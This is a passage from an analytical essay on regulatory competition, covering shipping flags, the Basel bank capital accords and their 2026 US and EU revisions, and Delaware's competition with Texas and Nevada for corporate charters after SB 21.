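Cavalcanti de Mello Filho proposes that other states refuse to recognise a flag whose government is plainly unwilling to control its ships. They could then act against a dangerous tanker without first proving it is stateless. The proposal has some merit, since the flag state's exclusive authority was always supposed to come with a duty of control. But a hostile government could abuse such a rule, much as China appears to have abused port inspections, and somebody would have to decide which flags had forfeited their rights. Enforcing the rule against Russia would also be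 dangerous, because Russian warships have begun to escort tankers through the waters where European states board them.

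## Bank capital: the Basel agreements

Bank regulators reached an agreement, whereas shipping registries never agreed to be stricter and ports made up for their laxity. Since 1988 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators, has set a minimum level of capital for banks that operate across borders. More than a hundred countries have written some version of its standards into law, even though the standards are not treaties and no court enforces them. But in March 2026 American regulators proposed to depart from the latest part of the agreement, and in June the EU softened its own rules, partly because of what the Americans were doing.

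### What capital is and who pays for it

A bank funds its loans mostly with deposits and borrowed money, which it has to repay. Capital is the rest, mainly shareholders' money and past profits that the bank has kept. If a bank has lent 100 million, using 92 million of deposits and 8 million of capital, its borrowers can default on 8 million before depositors lose anything. The bank lends out its capital like the rest of its money, rather than setting it aside.

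Shareholders bear a bank's losses first, so they expect a higher return than depositors do. Suppose they want 12 percent a year and depositors want 4 percent. With 8 million of capital, 100 million of loans cost the bank 0.96 + 3.68 = 4.64 million a year to fund. With only 4 million of capital, they cost 0.48 + 3.84 = 4.32 million. A bank from the laxer country can therefore charge 0.32 percentage points less and make the same profit. That could easily win it the business of a multinational company that can borrow in London, Tokyo or New York.

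The real gap is probably smaller. Modigliani and Miller's 1958 theorem implies that shareholders in a better-capitalised bank should accept a lower return, because their shares are safer. Some gap remains, since banks can usually deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable income, and creditors who expect a bailout will lend cheaply to a thinly capitalised bank. Kress (2026) points out in *Courting Crisis* that American banks have earned higher returns on equity than European ones ever since the 2008 financial crisis, despite higher capital requirements. American banks also have a large and profitable home market, so the comparison doesn't show that capital costs nothing, but strict requirements have evidently not done them serious harm.

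Bank capital also differs from ship safety in who suffers when the rule is too weak. Liberia loses little when a Liberian tanker breaks up off France, whereas a government whose big bank fails will usually have to rescue it with its own taxpayers' money. In the earlier games' terms, much more of *h* falls at home, so a government has some reason to be strict whatever its neighbours do. But banking crises are rare, and officials can easily underestimate a harm that may not arrive for twenty years.

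### The debt crisis and the 1988 accord

Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not keep up payments on its foreign debt, and other Latin American governments soon followed. The largest American banks had lent the region more than their total capital. The Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the debtor countries, and many voters saw this as a bailout of the banks. Congress agreed, but attached the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983. The act required regulators to set minimum capital levels, and the Federal Reserve and the Treasury to encourage other major banking countries to strengthen their own requirements.

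The second instruction mattered to American banks because Japanese banks, which operated with much less capital, were overtaking them as the world's largest international lenders. The Basel Committee had discussed a common standard for years without even agreeing on what counted as capital. So the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England negotiated with each other instead, and in January 1987 they announced a joint proposal with one definition of capital and one set of risk weights. The proposal carried an implied threat, because the two authorities could have applied it to any foreign bank that wanted to operate in New York or London.

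Japan joined them later in 1987, after winning a concession for its banks, which held large blocks of shares in other companies. The agreement let the banks count 45 percent of their unrealised gains on those shares as capital. The Committee published a draft for all its members in December and the final accord in July 1988, with a deadline at the end of 1992. The concession backfired when the Tokyo stock market collapsed in 1990, wiping out much of the banks' capital. The economists Joe Peek and Eric Rosengren later found that Japanese banks had cut their lending in the United States as a result.

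### One loan of 100 million

The accord set the minimum at 8 percent of risk-weighted assets, so the capital a loan requires is

8% × risk weight × size of the loan.

For a loan of 100 million, the 1988 weights gave these results:

| Borrower | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Government of an OECD country | 0% | 0 |
| Bank in an OECD country | 20% | 1.6 million |
| Household, secured on its home | 50% | 4 million |
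| Company | 100% | 8 million |

The weights were crude. A loan to the safest company required as much capital as a loan to a failing one, so a bank could raise its return without changing its capital requirement by selling safe loans and keeping risky ones. A promise to lend for less than a year required no capital, so banks offered companies 364-day credit lines.

Basel II, agreed in 2004, let large banks estimate risk with their own models. If a bank's model gives the company loan a weight of 40 percent, the requirement falls from 8 million to 3.2 million, although neither the loan nor the 8 percent minimum has changed. In 2007 the British mortgage lender Northern Rock got permission to use its own models. It raised its interim dividend by 30 percent because it expected to need less capital, but within two months depositors were queuing to withdraw their money.

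Models also made it hard to tell whether banks were following the same rule. In 2013 the Basel Committee had 32 large banking groups assess the same borrowers and found that differences between their models could raise or lower a reported capital ratio of 10 percent by as much as 2 percentage points.

After the 2008 crisis the Committee wrote Basel III, which raised the minimum and insisted on better-quality capital. Its final part, agreed in December 2017, contains an output floor. A bank may use its models, but its total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give:

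risk-weighted assets = max(model result, 72.5% × standard result).

If all the bank's lending were like the company loan, its requirement would rise from 3.2 million to 5.8 million. Because the floor applies to the total, a bank can have a very low weight on one loan if its model gives others higher weights. But the floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, or a government from approving one. Safety rules for AI agents that rely on providers' own risk assessments would face the same difficulty, because providers could gain from optimistic assessments and governments from accepting them.

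### Why governments agreed

Political scientists disagree about why the accord happened. Ethan Kapstein, in *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989), described regulators who wanted safer banks but feared that higher requirements at home would send business to foreign banks. A common minimum let them all raise requirements together. Kapstein thought the debt crisis had led central bankers to agree on why capital mattered, though he also gave weight to pressure from Washington and London. On this account, the accord solved something like the prisoner's dilemma in the home-rule game.

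Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors replied in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the accord was a transfer from Japanese banks to American ones, not a solution to a shared problem. They argued that Congress wanted to satisfy voters who were angry about the bailout without making American banks pay for it. An international standard allowed it to do both, because Japanese banks, which had less capital, would bear much of the cost. Japan accepted only because losing access to the American and British markets would have been worse.

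Their theory explains well why Congress acted when it did and why Japan resisted, but it explains the accord's results less well. John Wagster studied bank share prices around the announcements leading up to the accord, and found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32 percent while those in other countries' banks did not gain. The concession on unrealised gains may explain some of this, and Japanese shares were booming anyway. Still, if the accord was meant to take money from Japanese banks, investors didn't expect it to succeed.

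Beth Simmons offered a more general theory in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001). A dominant financial centre changes its rules for its own reasons, and other governments decide whether to copy it. If copying benefits them, they will do so with little prompting. Simmons thought this was largely true of bank capital, since investors and counterparties prefer well-capitalised banks. If other governments gain by staying lax and this harms the dominant centre, the centre will press them to change, as the United States did over money laundering.

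Simmons's theory fits the sequence of events best, since American law changed first, Britain joined, and the others followed within about eighteen months. The three theories differ on what would happen if the United States lost interest. If Kapstein is right, the other members would still have a shared problem and a reason to keep the standard. On the other two accounts, they should start to move away from it, because the pressure that produced the agreement would be gone.

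### Where lending goes when one country is stricter

Capital requirements are mainly home rules. A bank's home supervisor sets the requirement for the whole group, including its branches abroad. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, so it must also meet the requirements of the country where it operates. A foreign bank can therefore lend in London through a branch without meeting Britain's capital requirement.

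In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Shekhar Aiyar, Charles Calomiris and Tomasz Wieladek studied how British capital requirements affected bank lending between 1998 and 2007. Regulators set a separate requirement for each bank and changed it from time to time, so the economists could compare banks whose requirements had risen with those whose requirements had not. Banks under British rules lent less when their requirements rose. Branches of foreign banks, which were outside those rules, lent more and offset about a third of the reduction. This is good evidence of leakage, because the foreign branches were competing for the same borrowers in the same economy, but about two-thirds of the reduction remained.

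In *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows* (2012), Joel Houston, Chen Lin and Yue Ma examined how flows of bank money from 26 countries to about 120 others between 1996 and 2007 were related to differences in how strictly each country regulated its banks. Money moved from stricter countries to laxer ones. The effect was considerably stronger where the laxer country was rich and protected property and creditors well, so a government can't attract much lending just by abolishing its rules. This kind of comparison can't rule out all the other differences between countries that affect where banks lend.

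Strict rules can also change what a bank does abroad without making it move. In *When the Cat's Away the Mice Will Play* (2013), Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Gregory Udell studied lending by 155 banks to 9,613 firms in 16 countries, mostly in eastern Europe. Banks that faced higher minimum capital requirements at home had lower lending standards abroad, especially if their home supervisors were weak. Lending became safer in the home country, but some of the risk moved to its neighbours.

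All three studies describe what banks did, and none shows that a government lowered its requirements in response. They establish only one of the two conditions for a race, that *s* is above zero.

Basel III closes part of the gap with a reciprocity rule. A country that fears a credit boom can impose an extra capital requirement of up to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, called the countercyclical buffer, and other members must apply it to their own banks' loans in that country. If Sweden raises its buffer, French regulators make French banks hold more capital against their Swedish loans. The buffer works as a market-access rule, although each bank still answers to its home supervisor. Governments could do the same for AI agents by requiring providers based in their territory to follow the rules of the customer's country.

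### Grading one another's rules

The Basel Committee cannot punish a member. Since 2012 it has relied on peer assessment. Officials from several members compare another member's rules with the standard, and the Committee publishes a grade of compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant.

In December 2014 the Committee graded the EU's capital rules materially non-compliant, the only time a member has received an overall grade that low for these rules. It graded the EU non-compliant on one component, the capital that banks hold in case the other party to a derivative fails to pay, because the EU had exempted many trades with companies, pension funds and governments. In the same round, it graded the United States largely compliant overall but materially non-compliant on securitisation. The EU kept the main exemption and faced no penalty.

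Assessment had more effect on smaller members. Switzerland and Brazil, for example, amended their rules during their assessments and so earned better grades. Their banks depend more on acceptance by foreign supervisors than the EU's do. Such acceptance also matters to the United States, according to Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr. His *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Michael S. Barr* (2026) argues that adopting the Basel standards would assure foreign regulators that American banks face strong enough rules. A host country can make entry harder for a bank whose home supervision it distrusts, much as a port can inspect ships more often if it distrusts their flag state, but it is less likely to do this to a bank from New York than to one from a small country.

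The assessors mainly compare texts, so they can find an exemption in a regulation but will have more trouble noticing that a supervisor approves lenient risk models or overlooks breaches.

### The American re-proposal

American regulators first proposed their version of the final Basel III rules in 2023. According to Banking Dive, it would have raised the biggest banks' capital requirements by 19 percent, and Barr, then in charge of supervision at the Federal Reserve, later suggested 9 percent instead. Banks campaigned hard against the plan. Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules* reports that critics also argued it would put American banks at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. The regulators never finalised it.

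The US federal banking agencies published a new proposal on 19 March 2026. Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reproduces the official estimates. The Basel part alone would raise the largest banks' requirement for common equity, the highest-quality capital, by 1.4 percent. Combined with a lower surcharge on the biggest banks, it would cut the requirement by 2.4 percent, and changes to the Federal Reserve's annual stress tests would bring the cut to 4.8 percent. The Federal Reserve finalized changes to the stress tests on 30 September.

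Barr voted against the proposal, the only one of the seven governors to do so. He counts more than 20 material departures from Basel III that lower requirements, and fears that they could set off a "race to the bottom". The most striking concerns trading, where banks could still use their own models. Basel's output floor stops a model from lowering the requirement too far. The American proposal drops the floor, and also lets a bank use the standard result whenever its model gives a higher one. For a bank that did nothing but trade, with a standard result of 100, the two rules compare as follows:

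| Model result | Requirement under Basel | Requirement under the US proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 72.5 | 40 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 130 | 130 | 100 |

The bank benefits from an optimistic model and doesn't suffer from a pessimistic one.

The Federal Reserve's staff nonetheless told the governors that the proposal as a whole would require more capital than Basel does (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Open Board Meeting*, 2026). Both this and Barr's count can be true, because the United States would forbid banks to use their own models for ordinary lending, so they would lose the discount that European banks get on those loans. In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026), Michelle Bowman, who replaced Barr as head of supervision and led the work on the new proposal, calls this ban the largest departure from the standard.

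The total should do little to reassure other governments, however. A German bank competing with an American one for a derivatives trade is concerned with the capital each must hold against that trade, not the capital held against American mortgages. Even for trading, the direction of the change in requirements is disputed. The staff estimate that requirements for market risk, narrowly defined, would fall by about 6 percent once the stress-test changes are included. With derivatives counterparty risk and operational risk added, Debevoise's tables show requirements for trading-related business rising by 9.2 percent.

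Domestic politics and lobbying explain the weakening of the American rules better than a race does, though there is some evidence that the Americans acted because other countries had weakened theirs. Representative Andy Barr (not the governor), who chaired a House subcommittee on banking, complained in late 2025 that American regulators had long demanded more capital than other countries' standards did, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). Bowman also warned that excessive requirements can harm banks' competitiveness, but her main reasons were domestic: the rules overlapped with the stress tests, discouraged mortgage lending and pushed business towards non-bank lenders. She added that if the Basel Committee demanded "blind adherence", she would question whether the United States should take part in it. The regulators would very probably have lowered the requirements even if London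 and Brussels had applied Basel III in full and on time.

### Britain and the EU wait for the Americans

European governments have been much more open about reacting to other jurisdictions. The EU applied most of the final Basel III rules from 1 January 2025 but softened some of them. For example, until the end of 2032, banks can use lower risk weights for certain companies without credit ratings when calculating the output floor. The EU also delayed the new trading rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book.

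It could do so because Article 461a of the EU's capital regulation requires the Commission to monitor how other countries apply the trading rules, and lets it delay or amend the EU's version if they deviate significantly. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) explains that banks can easily compete across borders in wholesale markets. The Commission used the power in 2024 to postpone the rules by a year, mainly because the United States had not said when or how it would act. It used the power again in 2025.

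The Commission had then exhausted its power to delay, so in June 2026 it turned to amendments, which would last from 2027 to the end of 2029. A bank whose requirement would rise under the new rules can apply a multiplier that cancels the increase, while a bank whose requirement would fall keeps the reduction. If every affected bank uses the multiplier, the total capital requirement for trading can fall but can't rise. The Commission also suspended the consequences of failing a test of whether a bank's model matches its actual profits and losses, noting that other jurisdictions had made the test non-binding. "Europe's banks must be able to compete on equal terms," said Maria Luís Albuquerque, the responsible commissioner, quoted in Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* (2026).

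The European Commission consulted on the multiplier in November 2025, four months before the American re-proposal. Its regulation covers points on which other countries have deviated or are "extremely likely" to do so. A government can evidently take part in a race based on what it expects a rival to do.

Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, gave a similar reason in January 2025 when it postponed all of its version of the final rules to January 2027. It cited uncertainty about American timing, as well as competitiveness and growth. It has since postponed the part on trading models to 2028. *BoE's Bailey expects global consensus on FRTB internal models* (Devasabai, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Britain was reviewing the American and EU proposals before finalising that part. *PRA struggles to follow Fed's FRTB modelling moves* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that by September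 2026 the regulator was finding it hard to match the American changes, which experts thought gave banks more reason to use models.

The best evidence that competition mattered is the EU's choice of which rules to postpone. The final Basel III package covers both ordinary lending and trading. The Commission applied the lending rules on time but postponed the rules for trading, where customers can most easily switch to a foreign bank. A race to the bottom should produce this pattern, whereas general hostility to capital requirements would more likely have weakened both sets of rules. The delay may also have had other causes. The trading rules had technical problems, some of which the Commission describes, and lawmakers had not given the Commission an equivalent power to postpone the lending rules. But lawmakers withheld that power because they thought competition was strongest in trading.

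Canada and Japan had both applied the trading rules by mid-2024, while some other jurisdictions waited. But Canada later stopped raising its output floor, leaving it at 67.5 percent while it watched what other countries did.

### How much of the standard has held

No major financial centre has lowered its minimum capital requirement back below the original 8 percent since the accord took effect, and Basel III raised both the amount and the quality of capital required. Kress puts common equity across the American banking system at 13.4 percent of risk-weighted assets, and estimates that the 2026 proposals would lower it to about 12.9 percent. At the largest banks, the ratio was in the low single digits before the reforms that followed the 2008 crisis. Even if regulators adopt all the current proposals, banks will have far more capital than they had then.

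Between 2004 and 2008, governments formally kept the 8 percent capital requirement but let banks' models shrink the risk-weighted assets to which it applied. The output floor was meant to limit such reductions, and it is now the part of the standard most in doubt. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) says the American decision leaves the EU with difficult choices about its own floor. The common standard for trading has already begun to weaken, though the EU has not yet applied it in full.

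These events favour Simmons over Kapstein. When the United States wanted stricter rules in the 1980s, other countries followed, and now that it wants looser ones, Britain and the EU are adjusting theirs. Oatley and Nabors can explain why American interest in strict rules faded. Congress pushed for the accord when Japanese banks were winning business from American ones, and American banks are now more profitable than their European rivals. Kapstein is still partly right, because the EU has kept the rules for lending, where its own taxpayers would pay for a failure and foreign competition is weaker.

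The erosion may still stop. Bowman told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected the Federal Reserve to approve its final rule that month, Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman*. Meanwhile, the Commission has been planning permanent changes to its trading rules to ensure a level playing field with the United States, Wilkes (2026) reports in *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*. If it makes them, the EU will have given up part of the standard instead of waiting for the others to apply it.

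## Corporate chartering: New Jersey, Delaware and their challengers

Bank regulators could negotiate a common minimum standard, but American states have never had one for company law, although lawyers have complained of a race to the bottom there for more than a century. A company can change which state's law governs it without moving any employees, and Delaware earns almost a third of its revenue from companies that have chosen its law.

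### The internal affairs doctrine

A state creates a corporation by granting it a charter. Under the internal affairs doctrine, American courts apply the law of the chartering state to relations among a company's shareholders, directors and officers, wherever the company does business. That law determines when shareholders can sue directors, how far a controlling owner may profit from dealing with the company, and whether the board can block a takeover. If a Californian shareholder of a Delaware company sues its Californian directors in a Californian court, the judge will generally apply Delaware law.

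The doctrine is sensible because directors could not follow the conflicting rules of every state in which their company had shareholders. But it lets a company choose its own law. To switch states, the board proposes a move, the shareholders vote and the company files paperwork. Sonoma Pharmaceuticals, a Colorado company with a Delaware charter, told shareholders in 2026 that moving to Nevada would replace about $200,000 a year in Delaware fees with $650 (Anderson 2026, *The race for corporate America*).

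Much of continental Europe used to apply the law of the country where a company had its headquarters, which made switching far more expensive. In the *Centros* case of 1999, the European Court of Justice required Denmark to register a branch of an English company that its Danish owners had formed to avoid Denmark's minimum capital rule. Thousands of German businesses then formed English companies, and in 2008 Germany responded by creating a type of company that needs only one euro of capital. Governments now had to recognise one another's charters, although businesses were no more mobile than before.

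### How New Jersey lost its customers

In the late nineteenth century, most states didn't allow one corporation to own shares in another. New Jersey permitted it in 1889 and rewrote its company law in 1896 to suit large businesses. Standard Oil made its New Jersey company the parent of the whole group in 1899, and United States Steel took a New Jersey charter in 1901. Charter fees and taxes soon paid for much of the state's government. (Carruthers and Lamoreaux, as already mentioned, think the usual account exaggerates how far other states raced to match it.)

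Delaware copied much of New Jersey's law in 1899 and charged less. In 1913 Governor Woodrow Wilson, then president-elect, signed seven New Jersey laws that restricted holding companies and monopolistic practices. New charters went to Delaware instead. New Jersey repealed most of the restrictions within a few years, but the chartering business did not return.

The home-rule game predicts that a state that tightens its law alone will lose companies, as New Jersey did. The repeal's failure to win them back is harder to explain if companies simply want the laxest law. By then, lawyers were getting used to Delaware's statute, and each dispute its courts settled made the next one easier to predict. Sanga, who traced the charters of more than 22,000 public companies from 1930 to 2010, finds that firms responded more to one another's choices than to changes in the law. One legal shock raised Delaware's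 long-run share from 30 to 74 percent, mostly because later firms followed earlier ones. A state with that kind of lead can have some unpopular rules without losing many companies.

### What Delaware earns

Delaware's official forecasters expected franchise taxes, company fees and related filings to bring in $2.11 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2026, according to DEFAC's *Minutes of the Delaware Economic & Financial Advisory Council* (2026). That is 30 percent of the state's $7.0 billion revenue, or about $2,000 per resident. Related income, such as unclaimed property that passes to the state and taxes on legal services, brings the total close to $3 billion, according to Spotlight Delaware's *Civics 101 Special Series* (2026). The Delaware Department of State's *DOS Incorporation Report* (2026) lists 2,287,728 registered entities at the end of 2025, more than two for every resident.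 Only 425,765 of them were corporations, and most of the rest were limited liability companies (LLCs) and partnerships, which are simpler kinds of business.

In the terms of the earlier games, *s* is very large for Delaware and *h* is very small, because if its law lets managers enrich themselves at shareholders' expense, nearly all the shareholders who lose money live elsewhere. We would therefore expect Delaware to have the laxest company law, unless something protects those shareholders.

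Yet Delaware appears confident of keeping at least some of its customers. In May 2026 it raised the annual tax on LLCs and partnerships from $300 to $400, according to the Caesar Rodney Institute, a Delaware think tank that criticizes the increase. Owners of small LLCs take little notice of court rulings about billionaires, but revenue from corporations is more exposed to competition. DEFAC (2026) forecast no growth in corporate franchise tax revenue through 2028.

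### Who protects the shareholders

William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, started the modern debate in 1974. He argued that managers choose where a company is chartered, so a state that wants fees must please managers, which it does by weakening shareholders' rights. Magnuson quotes Cary's description of a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead". Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards for large companies.

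Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would notice if a state's law favoured managers at their expense. Suppose Delaware law lets managers take 10 from a company worth 100. Investors will then pay only 90 for the shares, so the company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same money. A bidder could also buy the company for 90, reincorporate it in a stricter state and replace the managers. Managers who want to raise capital or keep their jobs should therefore choose a state whose law investors like. Roberta Romano added in 1985 that Delaware's dependence on fees makes its good behaviour credible, because it would lose so much if companies stopped trusting it.

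Lucian Bebchuk accepted much of this for rules on which managers and shareholders want the same thing, such as quick and competent courts. He disagreed about rules that move money or power from one group to the other. Takeovers are the hardest case for Winter, because the threat of one is supposed to discipline managers, who can weaken it by choosing a state that restricts takeovers. Shareholders can usually vote down the board's proposal to move to another state but can't propose a move themselves, so they may never get the chance to vote for a state with better law.

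Marcel Kahan and Ehud Kamar questioned in 2002 whether there was a race at all. Other states earned almost nothing from out-of-state charters, and none had built a serious rival to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears company cases without a jury. On this view, Delaware is closer to a monopolist than a competitor. Mark Roe argued in 2003 that Delaware's main rival is the federal government. Congress can displace state company law, and did so in part with the Williams Act on takeover bids in 1968 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on auditing and governance in 2002.

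Roe's theory fits some of the timing. In 1977, three years after Cary called for federal standards, Delaware's Supreme Court made it harder for controlling owners to force out minority shareholders. The court dropped one of the new requirements in 1983, when the prospect of a federal law had faded. Judges also change their minds for other reasons, but neither Cary's theory nor Winter's easily explains why the court became stricter and then relaxed while competition among states stayed much the same.

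### Are Delaware companies worth more?

If Winter is right, investors should pay more for a company with good law. Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, tested this with Tobin's *Q*, which compares a company's market value with the cost of replacing its assets. In practice,

*Q* ≈ market value / book value,

so a company with assets of 100 on its books and a market value of 150 has a *Q* of 1.5. Daines compared 4,481 companies between 1981 and 1996, controlling for size, industry, profitability and other differences. Delaware companies had a *Q* about 5 percent higher, and they were more likely to receive takeover bids, which is awkward for Cary.

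The result was fragile. Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, point out that Daines's yearly estimates jump from 4 percent in 1991 to 12 percent in 1992, although Delaware's law barely changed. They also argue that selection could explain the gap in value. If a Delaware charter really added 5 percent to a company's value, the many companies that turned it down must have differed from those that chose Delaware in some way the data didn't record, such as the quality of their managers. The usual company characteristics explained only 13 percent of the choice between Delaware and other states.

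Subramanian (2002), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, refined the method and found a premium of 2 to 3 percent between 1991 and 1996, and no significant premium afterwards. The published version, Subramanian (2004), weakens Daines's case further because it finds the premium only among small companies, and only up to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 percent of the sample by size, showed no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002.

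Later studies have not settled the matter. *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) describes a study of 16 years of data on companies that file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which found a higher *Q* in Delaware. But *Is There a Delaware Effect for Controlled Firms?* (Fox, 2020) found little sign of a premium for companies with a controlling owner, though a premium could be hidden if weaker companies of this kind prefer Delaware. Lax law does not seem to do much harm either. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value* (Eldar, 2017) cites a study in which companies chartered in Nevada, which protects directors more than almost any other state, had a higher *Q* than those chartered in Delaware.

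Bebchuk and colleagues explain that even a solid premium would not show that competition works well. Suppose companies would be worth 100 if states did not compete, but competition makes every state's law worse and lowers their value to 90. If Delaware's experienced courts add 2, its companies are worth 92 and those elsewhere are worth 90. Comparing states would show Delaware's advantage but not the value that every company has lost, because competition has worsened the law in every state.

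Bebchuk and colleagues therefore prefer to study what attracts companies. Bebchuk and Cohen (2002), in *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate*, found that states with more anti-takeover laws kept more of their local companies and attracted more from elsewhere. California, which had no such laws, did badly. Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania passed extreme versions that reduced their companies' share prices, yet this did not hurt these states in the market for charters. This is good evidence for Bebchuk's theory, but causation may run partly the other way. Legislatures often passed these laws to protect a local company from a bidder, and states that keep more companies have more that might ask for protection.

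Eldar and Magnolfi's *Regulatory Competition and the Market for Corporate Law* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, using data on where companies chose to incorporate between 1995 and 2013. It allows for inertia, since a company may keep an old charter without liking it, and finds that most companies dislike laws that protect managers. Small companies account for Nevada's growth. The model is probably the better guide to what attracts companies now, because it separates recent choices from old ones, but a company's choice still shows only what the people who control it want.

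### The Musk ruling and Delaware's response

For most of this debate, Delaware had no serious challenger. In January 2024 its Court of Chancery cancelled a pay package for Elon Musk that Tesla had initially valued at about $56 billion. The judge ruled that Musk controlled Tesla and had failed to prove the package entirely fair to the company (O'Connell, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package*, 2025). Musk urged other companies to leave Delaware, and Tesla moved its charter to Texas that June. In December 2025 Delaware's Supreme Court restored the package and awarded the shareholder who had sued $1 in damages. It held that cancellation was the wrong remedy but did not decide whether the package was fair (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award*, 2025).

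In March 2025, before the court ruled, Delaware's legislature passed Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), about five weeks after its introduction. The law made it much easier for controlling owners to do business with their own companies. When shareholders challenge such a deal, the owner may have to prove that both the price and the process were fair. To avoid this, an owner previously needed approval from both independent directors and the other shareholders. Under SB 21, approval from either group is enough, unless the owner is buying out the other shareholders completely, according to Hogan Lovells' *SB 21 survives Delaware Supreme Court confirms validity of DGCL amendments*.

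Under SB 21, nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controlling owner. Musk had about 22 percent of Tesla's votes, so a judge could not have called him one under the new definition. The law also restricts shareholders' access to company records.

Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in the energy company Clearway, challenged the law in a suit over a $117 million purchase from Clearway's controlling owner. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 27 February 2026, including its application to most past deals. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended the law for the state, says supporters wanted to keep companies in Delaware and protect the revenue from them.

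Texas and Nevada changed their laws in the same months. A Texas law of May 2025 codified the presumption that directors act properly. It also lets a listed company set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent, that shareholders must own to sue on its behalf. Tesla soon adopted the full 3 percent. At Tesla's valuation on the day it moved to Texas, that stake would have cost more than $17 billion, whereas in Delaware the owner of a single share can sue. Nevada has shielded directors from most personal liability since 2001, and in 2025 it narrowed the duties of controlling shareholders.

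Delaware has thus moved towards its rivals without matching them. It also has advantages that a legislature can't quickly copy. Texas opened a specialised business court in 2024, but Nevada has only a pilot programme, because its voters would have to approve a permanent court with appointed judges.

### How many companies left

Between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, 33 public companies worth at least $250 million moved their charters out of Delaware and five moved in, according to Analysis Group's *DExit Trends*. That is between 1 and 2 percent of Delaware's companies of that size leaving. The pace is rising. Anderson counts 29 announced moves to Texas or Nevada in the first half of 2026, compared with 36 in all of 2025. ExxonMobil, once Standard Oil of New Jersey, moved its charter from New Jersey to Texas in July 2026.

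Newly listed companies are a better sign of which state people choose when they have no old charter to keep. Delaware's share of new listings worth at least $250 million fell to 77 percent in 2025 and recovered to 87 percent in the first half of 2026. Foley, which also counts smaller companies, puts the 2025 share at 62 percent. By value, Delaware's share in early 2026 was 7 percent, because SpaceX, which Musk also controls, listed with a Texas charter at $1.77 trillion.

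Many of the companies that leave have a dominant owner. In half of the 12 large departures in the first half of 2026, one shareholder had more than a third of the votes. Analysis Group's figures make it possible to estimate how everyone else voted. If the largest holder has a share *c* of the votes and voted in favour, and the total in favour is *v*, then the share of the other votes in favour is

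(*v* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

| Company | New state | Largest holder's votes | Total in favour | Other votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream Finders Homes | Texas | 84% | 86% | about 13% |
| Roblox | Nevada | 61% | 70% | about 23% |
| Voyager Technologies | Texas | 62% | 71% | about 24% |
| Liberty Media | Nevada | 49% | 70% | about 41% |
| Trade Desk | Nevada | 49% | 74% | about 49% |

The figures in the last column are rough. Companies often need approval from a majority of all shares, so not voting counts as voting against, and rounding greatly affects the Dream Finders figure. Still, at the first three companies the other shareholders could not have stopped the move, and most of them did not support it.

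At companies without a controlling shareholder, shareholder votes can decide whether the company moves. FirstCash moved to Texas with 54 percent of the vote, while Archer Aviation's proposal failed with 31 percent. Large investors do not generally oppose such moves, though. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, supported almost every company that sought to move to Texas, according to *Reincorporations* (2026).

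Share prices have hardly reacted. *Cross-firm empirical evidence*, an unsigned analysis of 47 recent movers by Reincorporation Tracker, finds an average change of 0.16 percent on the day companies disclosed the result of the vote, statistically indistinguishable from zero. This supports neither Cary nor Winter, though investors may have expected the result, and an average can hide gains at some companies and losses at others.

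### A race over one part of the law

SB 21 is a clearer case of competition weakening rules than anything in shipping or banking. Some companies left Delaware and others threatened to, rival states changed their laws to attract them, and Delaware loosened its own law to keep them. Business lawyers had disliked some of the Court of Chancery's rulings for years and would have lobbied for changes anyway. But the speed of the bill and the state's own reasons for it make it hard to believe that Delaware would have gone so far if companies could not have reincorporated elsewhere.

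Bebchuk's theory fits this episode best of the older ones. Delaware gave way on deals between controlling owners and their companies, where the person who benefits from weaker rules can also decide whether the company leaves. Kahan and Kamar's claim that other states don't compete was fair in 2002 but no longer holds for Texas and Nevada. Their point about money remains useful, because Anderson reports that Texas cares less about fees than about persuading companies to move some of their operations there too. Roe's theory explains little here because the pressure came from other states, not from Washington.

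Delaware may still have more freedom than its legislature thinks. When it banned companies from making shareholders who lost a lawsuit pay the other side's legal fees, companies incorporated elsewhere seem to have followed the ban too, perhaps because law firms changed their standard advice. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21* infers that a company can't fully escape Delaware law by leaving, which weakens the threat to leave.

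### What a charter does not control

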